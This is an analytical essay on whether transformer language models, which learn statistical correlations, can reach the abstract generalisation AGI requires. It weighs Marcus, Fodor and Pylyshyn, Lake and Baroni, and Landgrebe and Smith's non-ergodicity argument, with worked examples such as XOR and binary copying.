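# Can language models that learn correlations reach the abstract generalisation that AGI needs?

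## What the claim says and what its words mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Companies train these networks on a large share of the public internet, then refine them into assistants that answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design from 2017. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with human-level competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Several companies hope to reach it by building on language models.

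Critics hold that a transformer only maps inputs to outputs by non-linear correlation, and that nothing of that kind can acquire the general, abstract ways of acting that human intelligence requires. Their best-known slogan is "stochastic parrot". Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used it for a system that stitches together linguistic forms by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings but a corpus of text holds only the forms, so a model of the corpus has no access to what the words are about and no intention to communicate. They also cited experiments in which language models lost their apparent comprehension once researchers removed spurious cues from the tests.

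That argument is about meaning, and a system can generalise without it. A pocket calculator, for example, has no intention to communicate, yet it adds numbers that nobody has typed into it before.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 poll of 480 researchers in language processing. Of these, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it is a category error to talk of understanding in such systems, and whether the systems build anything like human concepts. Even if they do not, their enormous systems of correlations might still produce abilities equivalent to understanding. This possibility matters for AGI because most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, not how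 it does it.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the claim about generalisation runs as follows.

1. Training fits a transformer language model to the statistical patterns in its data, so that it maps a text to probabilities for what comes next.
2. A network that comes about in this way carries out only a correlational procedure, however non-linear.
3. No correlational procedure amounts to abstraction, meaning a rule or concept stated over variables, which applies to cases whatever their particular content.
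4. AGI requires abstraction, because it requires competent action in cases unlike those met before.
5. So no transformer language model can be AGI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "correlational" means the same thing throughout. Few people dispute that training fits the network to statistical patterns, and how much AGI requires depends on how it is defined. The argument therefore depends mostly on its two middle steps. The first infers what the network does from how it was trained, and the second infers what it can never do from what it does.

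Critics can reach the same conclusion without using the word "correlation". Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human behaviour and its surroundings never settle into a fixed distribution from which anyone could draw adequate training data. Their argument would apply to any machine that runs on a mathematical model, not only transformers.

### What a transformer computes

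Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4's tokeniser cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The network replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024).

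Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying the vector with a matrix of learned weights. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

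The softmax function turns scores into weights, and *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) writes the whole operation as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\mathsf T})V$. (Practical versions also divide the scores by a constant.) The weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the text, so the same network mixes different positions in different sentences. When the network processes the word "it", for instance, attention can put most of the weight on the noun that "it" stands for. Each layer runs several such heads in parallel.

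The feedforward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Without the non-linear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could compute only weighted sums.

After the last block, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the formula as $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u e)$, where $e$ is the final vector at a position and $W_u$ is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary.

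Training sets the weights, which start out random. For a text $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{N+1}$ and weights $\theta$, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

If the model reads "The cat is on the" and gives the next word, "mat", a probability of 0.25, that position adds $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Attention with Markov* (2024) uses the same loss for a vocabulary of two tokens.

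This loss is a case of cross-entropy, which *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) defines as $-\sum_v P_1(v) \log P_2(v)$ for a true distribution $P_1$ and a predicted one $P_2$. It is lowest when the two are equal. The same paper notes that cross-entropy ignores how similar the outcomes are to each other, so probability wrongly assigned to "rug" raises the loss exactly as much as the same amount wrongly assigned to "Tuesday". If the network learns that two words are similar, it does so because the similarity helps it predict words elsewhere in the text.

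To write text, the system picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. "Next-token prediction" can refer to this loop or to training, where the model always sees the true preceding text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns against confusing the two, because a model that predicts well from correct text may still go wrong when it has to continue from its own mistakes.

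### The data, the objective and the procedure

"Correlational" might describe a language model's training data, its training objective, or the procedure that the trained network carries out on an input. The data is correlational in that a corpus records which words occur together, and the objective is correlational in that the loss falls as the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the text. Mitchell and Krakauer call a language model a statistical model of "how the words and phrases in its training data correlate". That description easily fits the data and the objective, but the argument that language models cannot reach AGI depends on its being true of the procedure.

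The training loss depends only on a network's output probabilities, so it does not directly constrain how the network computes them. For example, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a training text contains the correct sums for 9,000 of them. One network stores those 9,000 answers and guesses on the rest, while another adds the digits and carries the one. If both give the right answer the same probability on every pair in the text, they have the same loss on it. Testing them on the missing 1,000 pairs would show that they learned different procedures from the same data and objective.

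Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) uses an analogy from biology to make the same distinction between objective and procedure. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about the sum. The analogy is a good argument against inferring a system's procedure from its training objective, but it doesn't show whether any particular language model adds by carrying digits or by recalling memorised answers.

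Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for denying that a system has some capacity merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms, such as statistics or linear algebra. A piano can produce harmony even though its workings can be described as hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner accept that such an argument becomes sound if someone adds evidence that systems of that kind are inherently incapable of what is being denied, so the critic may still be right but needs to supply that evidence.

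There are reasons to take seriously the possibility that a language model might be using only memorised answers or shallow correlations. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly because its builders have stored an answer to everything an interrogator might ask. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Real networks can also memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner cite work in which networks memorised the answers to millions of data points that researchers had labelled at random, so there was no principle to learn. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an intermediate case, in which BERT, an early language model, scored close to people on a test of picking the statement that fits a short argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to give away the right choice. When they altered the test to remove this help, BERT's score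 fell to roughly the level of guessing. It took this experiment to establish that BERT had been relying on a shallow correlation.

The other half of the complaint, that the network "only maps inputs to outputs", does not rule out any ability. Every program that takes an input and returns an output does this, including programs that sort lists or check mathematical proofs. The limits on how much a transformer can compute in one pass come from its particular structure.

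### Zero correlation and an exact rule

In statistics, correlation in the narrow sense measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Critics who speak of "non-linear correlation" usually mean statistical dependence, a much broader term for any relation in which knowing one quantity changes the probabilities of another. The exclusive-or function (XOR) shows how much the two concepts differ.

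Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. Let $y$ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between $x_1$ and $y$ is proportional to their covariance, $E[x_1 y] - E[x_1]E[y]$. The product $x_1 y$ equals 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which happens a quarter of the time, and $E[x_1]E[y] = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. So the covariance is zero, and by symmetry it is zero for $x_2$ as well. Each bit on its own is also independent of $y$, so learning that $x_1 = 1$ leaves the probability that $y = 1$ at ½. If we predict $y$ with a weighted sum of the two bits plus a constant, we minimise the expected squared error by predicting ½ every time.

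Two relu units are enough to get it exactly right:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is an ordinary feedforward layer, like those in every transformer, and it computes a rule of logic. If that rule counts as a "non-linear correlation" between the pair of bits and $y$, then so does every exact rule, and the term no longer describes a limitation.

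This is where the premises start to pull against each other. If "correlational" has its narrow sense, the claim that a trained network carries out only a correlational procedure is false. If it means statistical dependence of any sort, the claim that no such procedure amounts to abstraction is false, or at least needs a separate argument, since rules are dependences too. A middle sense is available: a correlational procedure could be one that relies on cues which happen to hold in the training data and fail elsewhere, as BERT's did. That version is worth arguing about. Whether a given network works this way is then a question of fact. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark that deep learning is "curve fitting" concerns yet another gap, between observing a variable and setting it.)

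Somebody chose the weights in this example by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them. The formula is also exact for its four two-bit inputs but does not implement the natural extension of XOR to more bits, which gives 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. For three bits that all equal 1, the formula gives $3 - 2 \cdot 2 = -1$ instead of 1. Adding a third term, $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, corrects the formula for three bits but not for four.

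### Grades of abstract generalisation

Whether a system "generalises" depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones. We can separate four grades of generalisation, here with examples from addition and from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP.

| What is new | Addition | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of a familiar kind | Two-digit sums absent from training | Commands drawn at random from the same set |
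| Combinations of familiar parts | A familiar sum inside a familiar type of word problem, never before together | "Jump twice", after "jump" alone and "walk twice" |
| Length or size | Ten-digit sums after training on sums up to five digits | Action sequences longer than any in training |
| The task itself | An invented operation, explained once | A different command language, learned from a few examples |

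Statistical learning theory's usual guarantees make a model's average loss on a large sample a fair guide to its loss on new cases only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith rightly stress that the guarantee lapses when the distribution shifts. But a model can still succeed without it. For example, the network that carries the one can add two numbers it has not seen, even without a statistical theorem to guarantee the result.

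Experiments have tested whether neural networks can generalise to new combinations and greater lengths. According to Millière and Buckner, early networks did much worse on the SCAN test set than on the training set, but later transformers reached good to perfect accuracy on SCAN and similar tests. These improvements came from changes to the design, extra training examples that highlighted the structure, or training on a stream of many related tasks. The early failures therefore did not mark a fixed limit of neural networks, although an unmodified transformer with ordinary training may still fall short. These tests use artificial languages because, when a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is nearly impossible to rule out that the "new" pattern was in the training data.

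Wholly new tasks are the hardest to define, because whether a task is new depends on how it is described. An invented operation on numbers is new, but applying it can also be described as following instructions, which is familiar. Millière and Buckner note that language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A sceptic can describe this as completing a familiar type of pattern, and Millière and Buckner allow that description. The remaining dispute is over how unfamiliar a task can be before in-context learning fails.

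### What AGI would demand

How much abstract generalisation AGI needs depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, make each worth ten points, and count only a score of 100% as AGI. One of the ten is on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving novel problems without relying exclusively on previously learned habits and schemas. GPT-4 (2023) scored zero out of ten on it, and GPT-5 (2025) scored seven. Their totals were 27% and 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Under this definition, abstraction is necessary, but only at the level of educated adults, and a model that reasoned perfectly could still fall short of AGI because it lacked memory.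 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not settle whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a framework by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do) and requires both for AGI. Under this framework, a system could in theory qualify by being trained thoroughly on every required task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that finite resources rule this out, and proposes instead to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, so the test would consist entirely of tasks new to the system.

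Landgrebe and Smith use the strictest definition of intelligence, the ability to respond adequately to a situation "without any preparation". Taken literally, this would exclude most of what people do, because it depends on years of learning. If they mean only that nobody prepared the person for this particular situation, the standard is reasonable, but it is then less clear that a model which follows instructions for an invented game fails to meet it.

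### Four readings of "in principle"

Someone who thinks that a language model "cannot, in principle" generalise abstractly may mean any of the following.

- **Representable:** no setting of the network's weights carries out the required procedure.
- **Learnable by some method:** suitable weights exist, but no training method, with any data that anyone could obtain, would find them.
- **Learnable by present training:** some method would find them, but next-token prediction and its current supplements do not.
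- **Affordable:** present training would get there, at a cost in data, energy or money that nobody can pay.

Evidence for one of these may be no evidence for another. The universal approximation theorems show that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, some network with a single hidden layer has weights that approximate it as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and conclude that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". They object that the theorems do not show whether training on finite data ever finds the weights, and that they assume a stable function to approximate, which they think human behaviour does not supply. Their impossibility claim is therefore that no method can obtain the model. A failed experiment with a current model is evidence only about present training. A success shows more, because if training did find the procedure,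 then at least for that task the weights exist, a method finds them and somebody paid for it.

The resources a system needs should be considered separately, because rote learning can imitate ability on small problems. A table of all sums of two two-digit numbers is small, but a table for two ten-digit numbers would need about $10^{20}$ entries. Relying on stored answers would then be possible in principle but unworkable in practice, while the carrying rule stays short however long the numbers are.

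### What counts as a language model

The description so far fits a network that has only been pre-trained, which means trained purely to predict the next token. Current systems are then trained further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's responses, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the first model is trained to produce responses that the second scores highly. Developers also reward models for reaching correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and many can search the web or run programs.

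Alexander reports that some readers regard the further training as extra layers on a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. This is a fair description of the network's form, since it still takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. But the objective has changed, because a reward for a correct proof doesn't measure resemblance to the corpus. Written reasoning also changes the computation, because each step becomes input for the next. Tools extend the system beyond the network. When an assistant multiplies two twenty-digit numbers by running a program, the correct answer is evidence about the assistant as a whole, because the network wrote the program and copied out the result but didn't do the multiplication.

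## The case that learned correlation cannot become general intelligence

To show that language models can never reach AGI, critics must explain why a network fitted to statistical patterns could not learn to follow a general rule. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offered an explanation in 1988, almost thirty years before the transformer was introduced.

### Thoughts with parts

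Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". This property of human thought is called systematicity. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. If the mind contains symbols for dog, cat and chasing, and a rule for combining them, then whoever can think the first thought can think the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn called such a system a language of thought. They argued that connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, could not explain systematicity because it lacked this level of structured symbols.

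*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) sets out the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma. If a network merely associates unstructured representations, it will not explain much of cognition. If it processes structured representations, it only implements a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program, and psychologists learn nothing new about cognition from it.

This is a serious problem for a psychologist who hopes that networks will replace symbols, but much less serious for an engineer, because a network that implements a symbol system has all the abilities of that system. The dilemma therefore counts against AGI only if networks cannot have structured representations at all. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build such representations. Whether a network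 can learn the structure through training is a harder question, and an experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus seemed to show that it cannot.

### Copying odd numbers

In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that a network must generalise outside the space of its training examples to apply a universal rule to any item, and that the popular networks of the time could not do so. In his test, a network has to copy five-digit binary numbers. It trains only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and then has to copy odd ones. People do this easily after a few examples.

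The simplest network for the task has one weight from each input digit to each output digit. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th input digit, output $j$ is

$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_{ji}\, x_i .$$

Training on squared error changes each weight, after each example, by

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta\,(t_j - y_j)\,x_i ,$$

where $t_j$ is the correct digit and $\eta$ is a small step size.

Suppose the network is training on 6, which is 00110 in binary, and its third output is 0.2 when it should be 1. The third and fourth inputs are both 1, so $w_{33}$ and $w_{34}$ each rise by $0.8\eta$. Raising $w_{34}$ is a mistake, since the fourth digit should not affect the third output, but training on 2 (00010) lowers it again. Over many examples, the weights between the first four digits settle at the correct values.

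The weights from the fifth input, however, keep their random starting values even after a million passes through the data. In 00110 the fifth digit is 0, so the formula multiplies any error by zero, and $w_{15}$ to $w_{55}$ do not change. The same happens with every even number. The weights from the other digits into the fifth output shrink towards zero, because the correct answer there is always 0.

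If the untouched weights started near zero, the trained network responds to 7, which is 00111, with approximately 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which is 6. Extra layers do not help, because the update to any weight leaving the fifth input is still multiplied by $x_5$, which is 0 throughout training.

Jeff Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, ran this experiment and then tried four modifications.

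| Network | Error on even numbers | Error on odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.000008 | 0.99 |
| Digits recoded, with 0 entered as 1 and 1 as 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |
| Weight matrix constrained to be orthogonal | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| Same weights applied at every position | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |
| Digits first combined into a single number | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |

An error of 0.99 is about what we'd expect if the plain network gets one digit in each odd number completely wrong. So a network can have almost no training loss and still have learned nothing about copying the last digit. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus concludes more generally that such networks are good at memorising examples and interpolating between them, and poor at anything outside the region the examples cover.

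All four modifications fix the problem, although some are not very interesting. Recoding the digits works only because the constant last digit becomes a 1, which lets training adjust its weights. Mitchell and colleagues call this "a cheap hack" that would fail if the training data contained more than one fixed digit. Applying the same weights at every position is a better solution, because whatever the network learns about copying the fourth digit then applies to the fifth, and to the fiftieth in a longer number. Mitchell and colleagues think people do much the same, seeing that each output position corresponds to an input position and repeating one operation.

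A transformer also applies the same matrices at every position, so Marcus's network is a poor model of it in this respect. But a transformer has a similar weakness in its vocabulary. Each token has its own input vector, and if a token never occurs in the training text, its vector stays untrained, like the weights from the fifth digit. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) analyses this problem mathematically for the task of judging whether two symbols are the same. A broad class of learners, including deep feedforward networks, cannot extend the judgement to new symbols if every symbol has its own input unit, but they generalise partially if symbols share features. In practice, tokenisers split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so a language model seldom receives an entirely new symbol.

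It is also unclear what the right answer to Marcus's test is. The even numbers fit the rules "copy every digit" and "copy the first four digits and write 0" equally well. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the data do not determine a unique solution. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) suggests that people find the task easy because the identity function stands out to them. If so, people succeed because they bring an assumption that the examples don't contain.

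I think a network trained on a narrow set of examples will not learn a universal rule unless something else favours that rule. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) supports this. Widening the hidden layer made no difference to whether feedforward networks learned to recognise identical inputs, but adding units that compare inputs directly brought almost perfect generalisation, even from little data. Marcus himself accepted in 1998 that an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the limitation. So the experiment does not show that networks can never favour the right rule, and it leaves open whether they could learn to do so without a designer building it in.

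### Learning to combine

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to teach a network systematic generalisation through practice. They invented a language in which some words name coloured circles and others name operations on them. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps the sequences on either side of it. So "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

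Twenty-five adults studied 14 instructions with their correct outputs, then had to work out the outputs for 10 new instructions. They were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the output had to be longer than any they had studied.

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. It trained on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word could name a colour in one episode and an operation in the next, so memorising its meaning did not help. In each episode, the network read study examples and a new instruction, then had to produce the output. In this method, called meta-learning, the network practises learning new tasks. Lake and Baroni kept the grammar they had given to people out of the training episodes and froze the weights before the test.

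In the best of ten training runs, the network's most probable answer was right for every new instruction. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers from its probabilities, 82.4% were right overall, and 77.8% on the longer outputs. These sampled scores are close to the human figures partly because the training answers included typical human mistakes at about the human rate, so the perfect score is more informative for our question.

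They also used SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump twice". In one version, "jump" appears only on its own in the training set, and the network must then use it in longer commands. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong. With meta-learning, the same basic architecture got 0.22% wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique therefore fits the first network well but the second poorly, and the difference came from training.

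The meta-trained network got every SCAN command wrong when the required action sequence was longer than those in training. It also got everything wrong on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the individual items are unfamiliar, but that meta-learning alone will not make a standard network generalise beyond that.

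The network could use a new word correctly in new combinations, which is a large part of what critics said a network could not do. A critic can still fairly say that Marcus's boundary has only moved up a level, because the network did this by interpolating between grammars instead of between sentences. But people also get a great deal of practice. Lake and Baroni point out that young children cannot combine functions as adults do, and that mathematics, logic and programming take years of schooling. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports similar generalisation on a different task, in which a meta-trained network inferred rules from examples and applied them to combinations of colours and animals that the examples had left out.

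After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some critics applied a version of the symbol argument to transformers. They held that a transformer stores complex statistical associations between words but forms no explicit symbolic representations, and that it therefore struggles to combine known elements by abstract rules. They thought it invents facts for the same reason, since the same associations produce both its true and false sentences. They considered these limitations intrinsic to the architecture and the way it is trained.

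Lake and Baroni's network generalised systematically without a built-in symbolic component, so it is hard to defend the claim that systematic generalisation requires explicit symbols. The critics also accepted that transformers had sometimes passed tests of combination after special training, which suggests that the limit lies in ordinary training rather than in the architecture. Their doubts about the models of the time had better support, because Lake and Baroni found in preliminary experiments that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4. The critics also predicted that rising costs and a shortage of good text would soon slow progress, but such a slowdown would reflect developers' limited resources and would not show that the ability was out of reach in principle.

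### A world without a fixed distribution

Lake and Baroni generated all their training and test grammars with a single procedure. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no such procedure underlies human life, and if they are right, more practice will not help. Their October 2026 essay starts from the point, noted earlier, that the statistical guarantee holds only if the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their environment and change how their parts interact. They argue that such systems behave non-ergodically, so the distribution in use always differs from the one in training, and no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

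A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one instance for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many instances at a single moment. For a quantity $X$ that changes over time,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one is as informative as taking a snapshot of all of them. This is no longer true if somebody heats or shakes the bottle.

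Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble borrowed from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, depending on a fair coin flip. The average growth factor across players is $\tfrac12(1.5) + \tfrac12(0.6) = 1.05$, a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from 100 to 150 and then to 90. The typical growth factor per round is $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, a loss of about 5%.

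After two rounds, the four possible sequences of wins and losses leave a player with 225, 90, 90 or 36. The average is 110.25, although three of the four sequences lose money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is over 13,000, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 0.52. A few extremely lucky players raise the average, and anyone who took it as a forecast of their own wealth would probably be ruined.

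The gamble is a good warning against careless averaging, but learning can still succeed in it. Its rule never changes, so someone who recorded the growth factors for a while would find that they are 1.5 and 0.6 and come up about equally often. The logarithm of the growth factor is even ergodic, averaging $\tfrac12(\ln 1.5 + \ln 0.6) \approx -0.053$ both for one player over a long time and for many players in one round. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems and should not lead anyone to treat those systems as regular.

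They infer a change of distribution from non-ergodicity too quickly. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Somebody draws one at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, because half of all first tosses are heads but the share of heads in any single sequence settles at 90% or 10%. Yet the distribution over sequences is fixed, and a learner who has seen many of them does well on a new one. After three heads in a row, the probability that this is the 90% coin is $0.729/(0.729 + 0.001)$, or over 99%, so the learner should expect heads about 90% of the time.

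Landgrebe and Smith therefore need the stronger premise that the world changes in ways that past data cannot help predict. Some changes may be like that, but a learner who finds a stable law can predict far beyond the data. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet with an orbital period of about 75 years, twice as long as any Newton had known. A system that had only averaged the known orbits could not have made this prediction.

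### Would the argument rule out people?

People also learn from a limited past and then act in a changing world. If nobody can draw an adequate sample of human life, then nobody's upbringing is an adequate sample either, and people lack the statistical guarantee just as machines do. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope anyway, and they equate this ability with intelligence. They also describe their position as a strict form of materialism, so they cannot appeal to anything non-physical in the brain. By their own account, then, at least one physical system manages without the guarantee, so lacking it cannot be enough to make a machine fail.

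Proponents of this view can answer that a computer depends on a mathematical model and a brain does not. That difference may be real, but it needs its own argument. It is also unclear how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody reliably predicts stock market crashes, and the best tools for dealing with hurricanes include approximate computer models. If rough models are good enough for coping, a machine may be able to cope with them too, and if they aren't, people also fail the standard.

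In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) makes a similar objection to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book. He argues that every model leaves things out, including the models people act on, and that leaving things out is part of what makes action possible. For instance, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, but it does not need a mathematical proof of perfect safety.

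Rapaport also disputes that AGI would require a model of the whole brain. He distinguishes simulating an ability, which means computing the same function by any method, from emulating it, which means computing it in the same way, perhaps even with the same algorithm. Human abilities vary widely, so an AGI only has to simulate them well enough to fall within the human range. Scientists can build a model that produces realistic hurricanes without being able to predict the minute at which a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, a machine with human-level competence would not have to be a copy of any actual person.

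In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith reply to the argument that if a computer can in principle simulate every physical system, it can simulate a brain. They say that the premise is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the initial state of some $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a person's brain doesn't predict an open environment either, at least not in the sense they require. If an exact simulation responded to new events as that person would, it would have human-level intelligence.

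Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is also stronger than their evidence for it. Rapaport distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics could. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. He derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program that could do this exists. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They write in 2026 that they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics, with or without optimisation algorithms. This is a prediction about what people will discover, and it may be correct, but it does not prove that such mathematics is impossible.

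Rapaport still thinks that language models lack a real ability to remember, reason and revise beliefs, and that AGI will need other methods alongside them. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith's argument could show at most that statistical modelling by neural networks will not be enough by itself. Even that conclusion needs evidence about how trained networks behave when conditions change, since the lack of a guarantee that they will work does not show that they will fail.

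### Like outputs from unlike processes

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already match people across a wide range of tasks. According to Salvaggio (2026) in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Chen and colleagues apply the standard we use to credit other people with general intelligence, which requires breadth and depth but not perfection. Salvaggio traces their argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of.

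Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 psychology experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons also sorted new photographs correctly, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that this does not imply abstraction, transfer or flexible reasoning beyond the setting in which the birds were trained.

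Quattrociocchi and colleagues support their comparison of people and language models with a study in which both judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final classifications often agreed, but the criteria behind them differed. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident classifications even when the input explicitly marked the evidence as uncertain. The researchers call this "epistemia", meaning that the models substitute what sounds plausible for an evaluation of the evidence.

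Critics are right that two systems can give the same outputs on a limited test while using different processes. A stored table of sums and a network that adds by carrying digits give the same answers on every sum in the table. But a different process isn't necessarily worse. A calculator adds correctly, though it doesn't add the way a child does. The difference matters for AGI if it causes failures on other problems, as when the table fails on sums it doesn't contain.

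The news study fits this description rather well. Researchers found the difference by also examining how confidence changed with the quality of the evidence and what reasons accompanied each judgement. The result counts against the models because overconfidence is a practical defect in a system or person that has to act on incomplete information. However, it is evidence only about the models studied, and does not show that statistical learning itself causes the defect or that further training could not remove it.

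Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, which is weaker. They use one estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and another source which reports that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Low returns could reflect unreliable models, but they could also reflect cost, regulation or the time firms take to reorganise their work. Some of their evidence on how many workplace tasks AI can perform dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about later systems.

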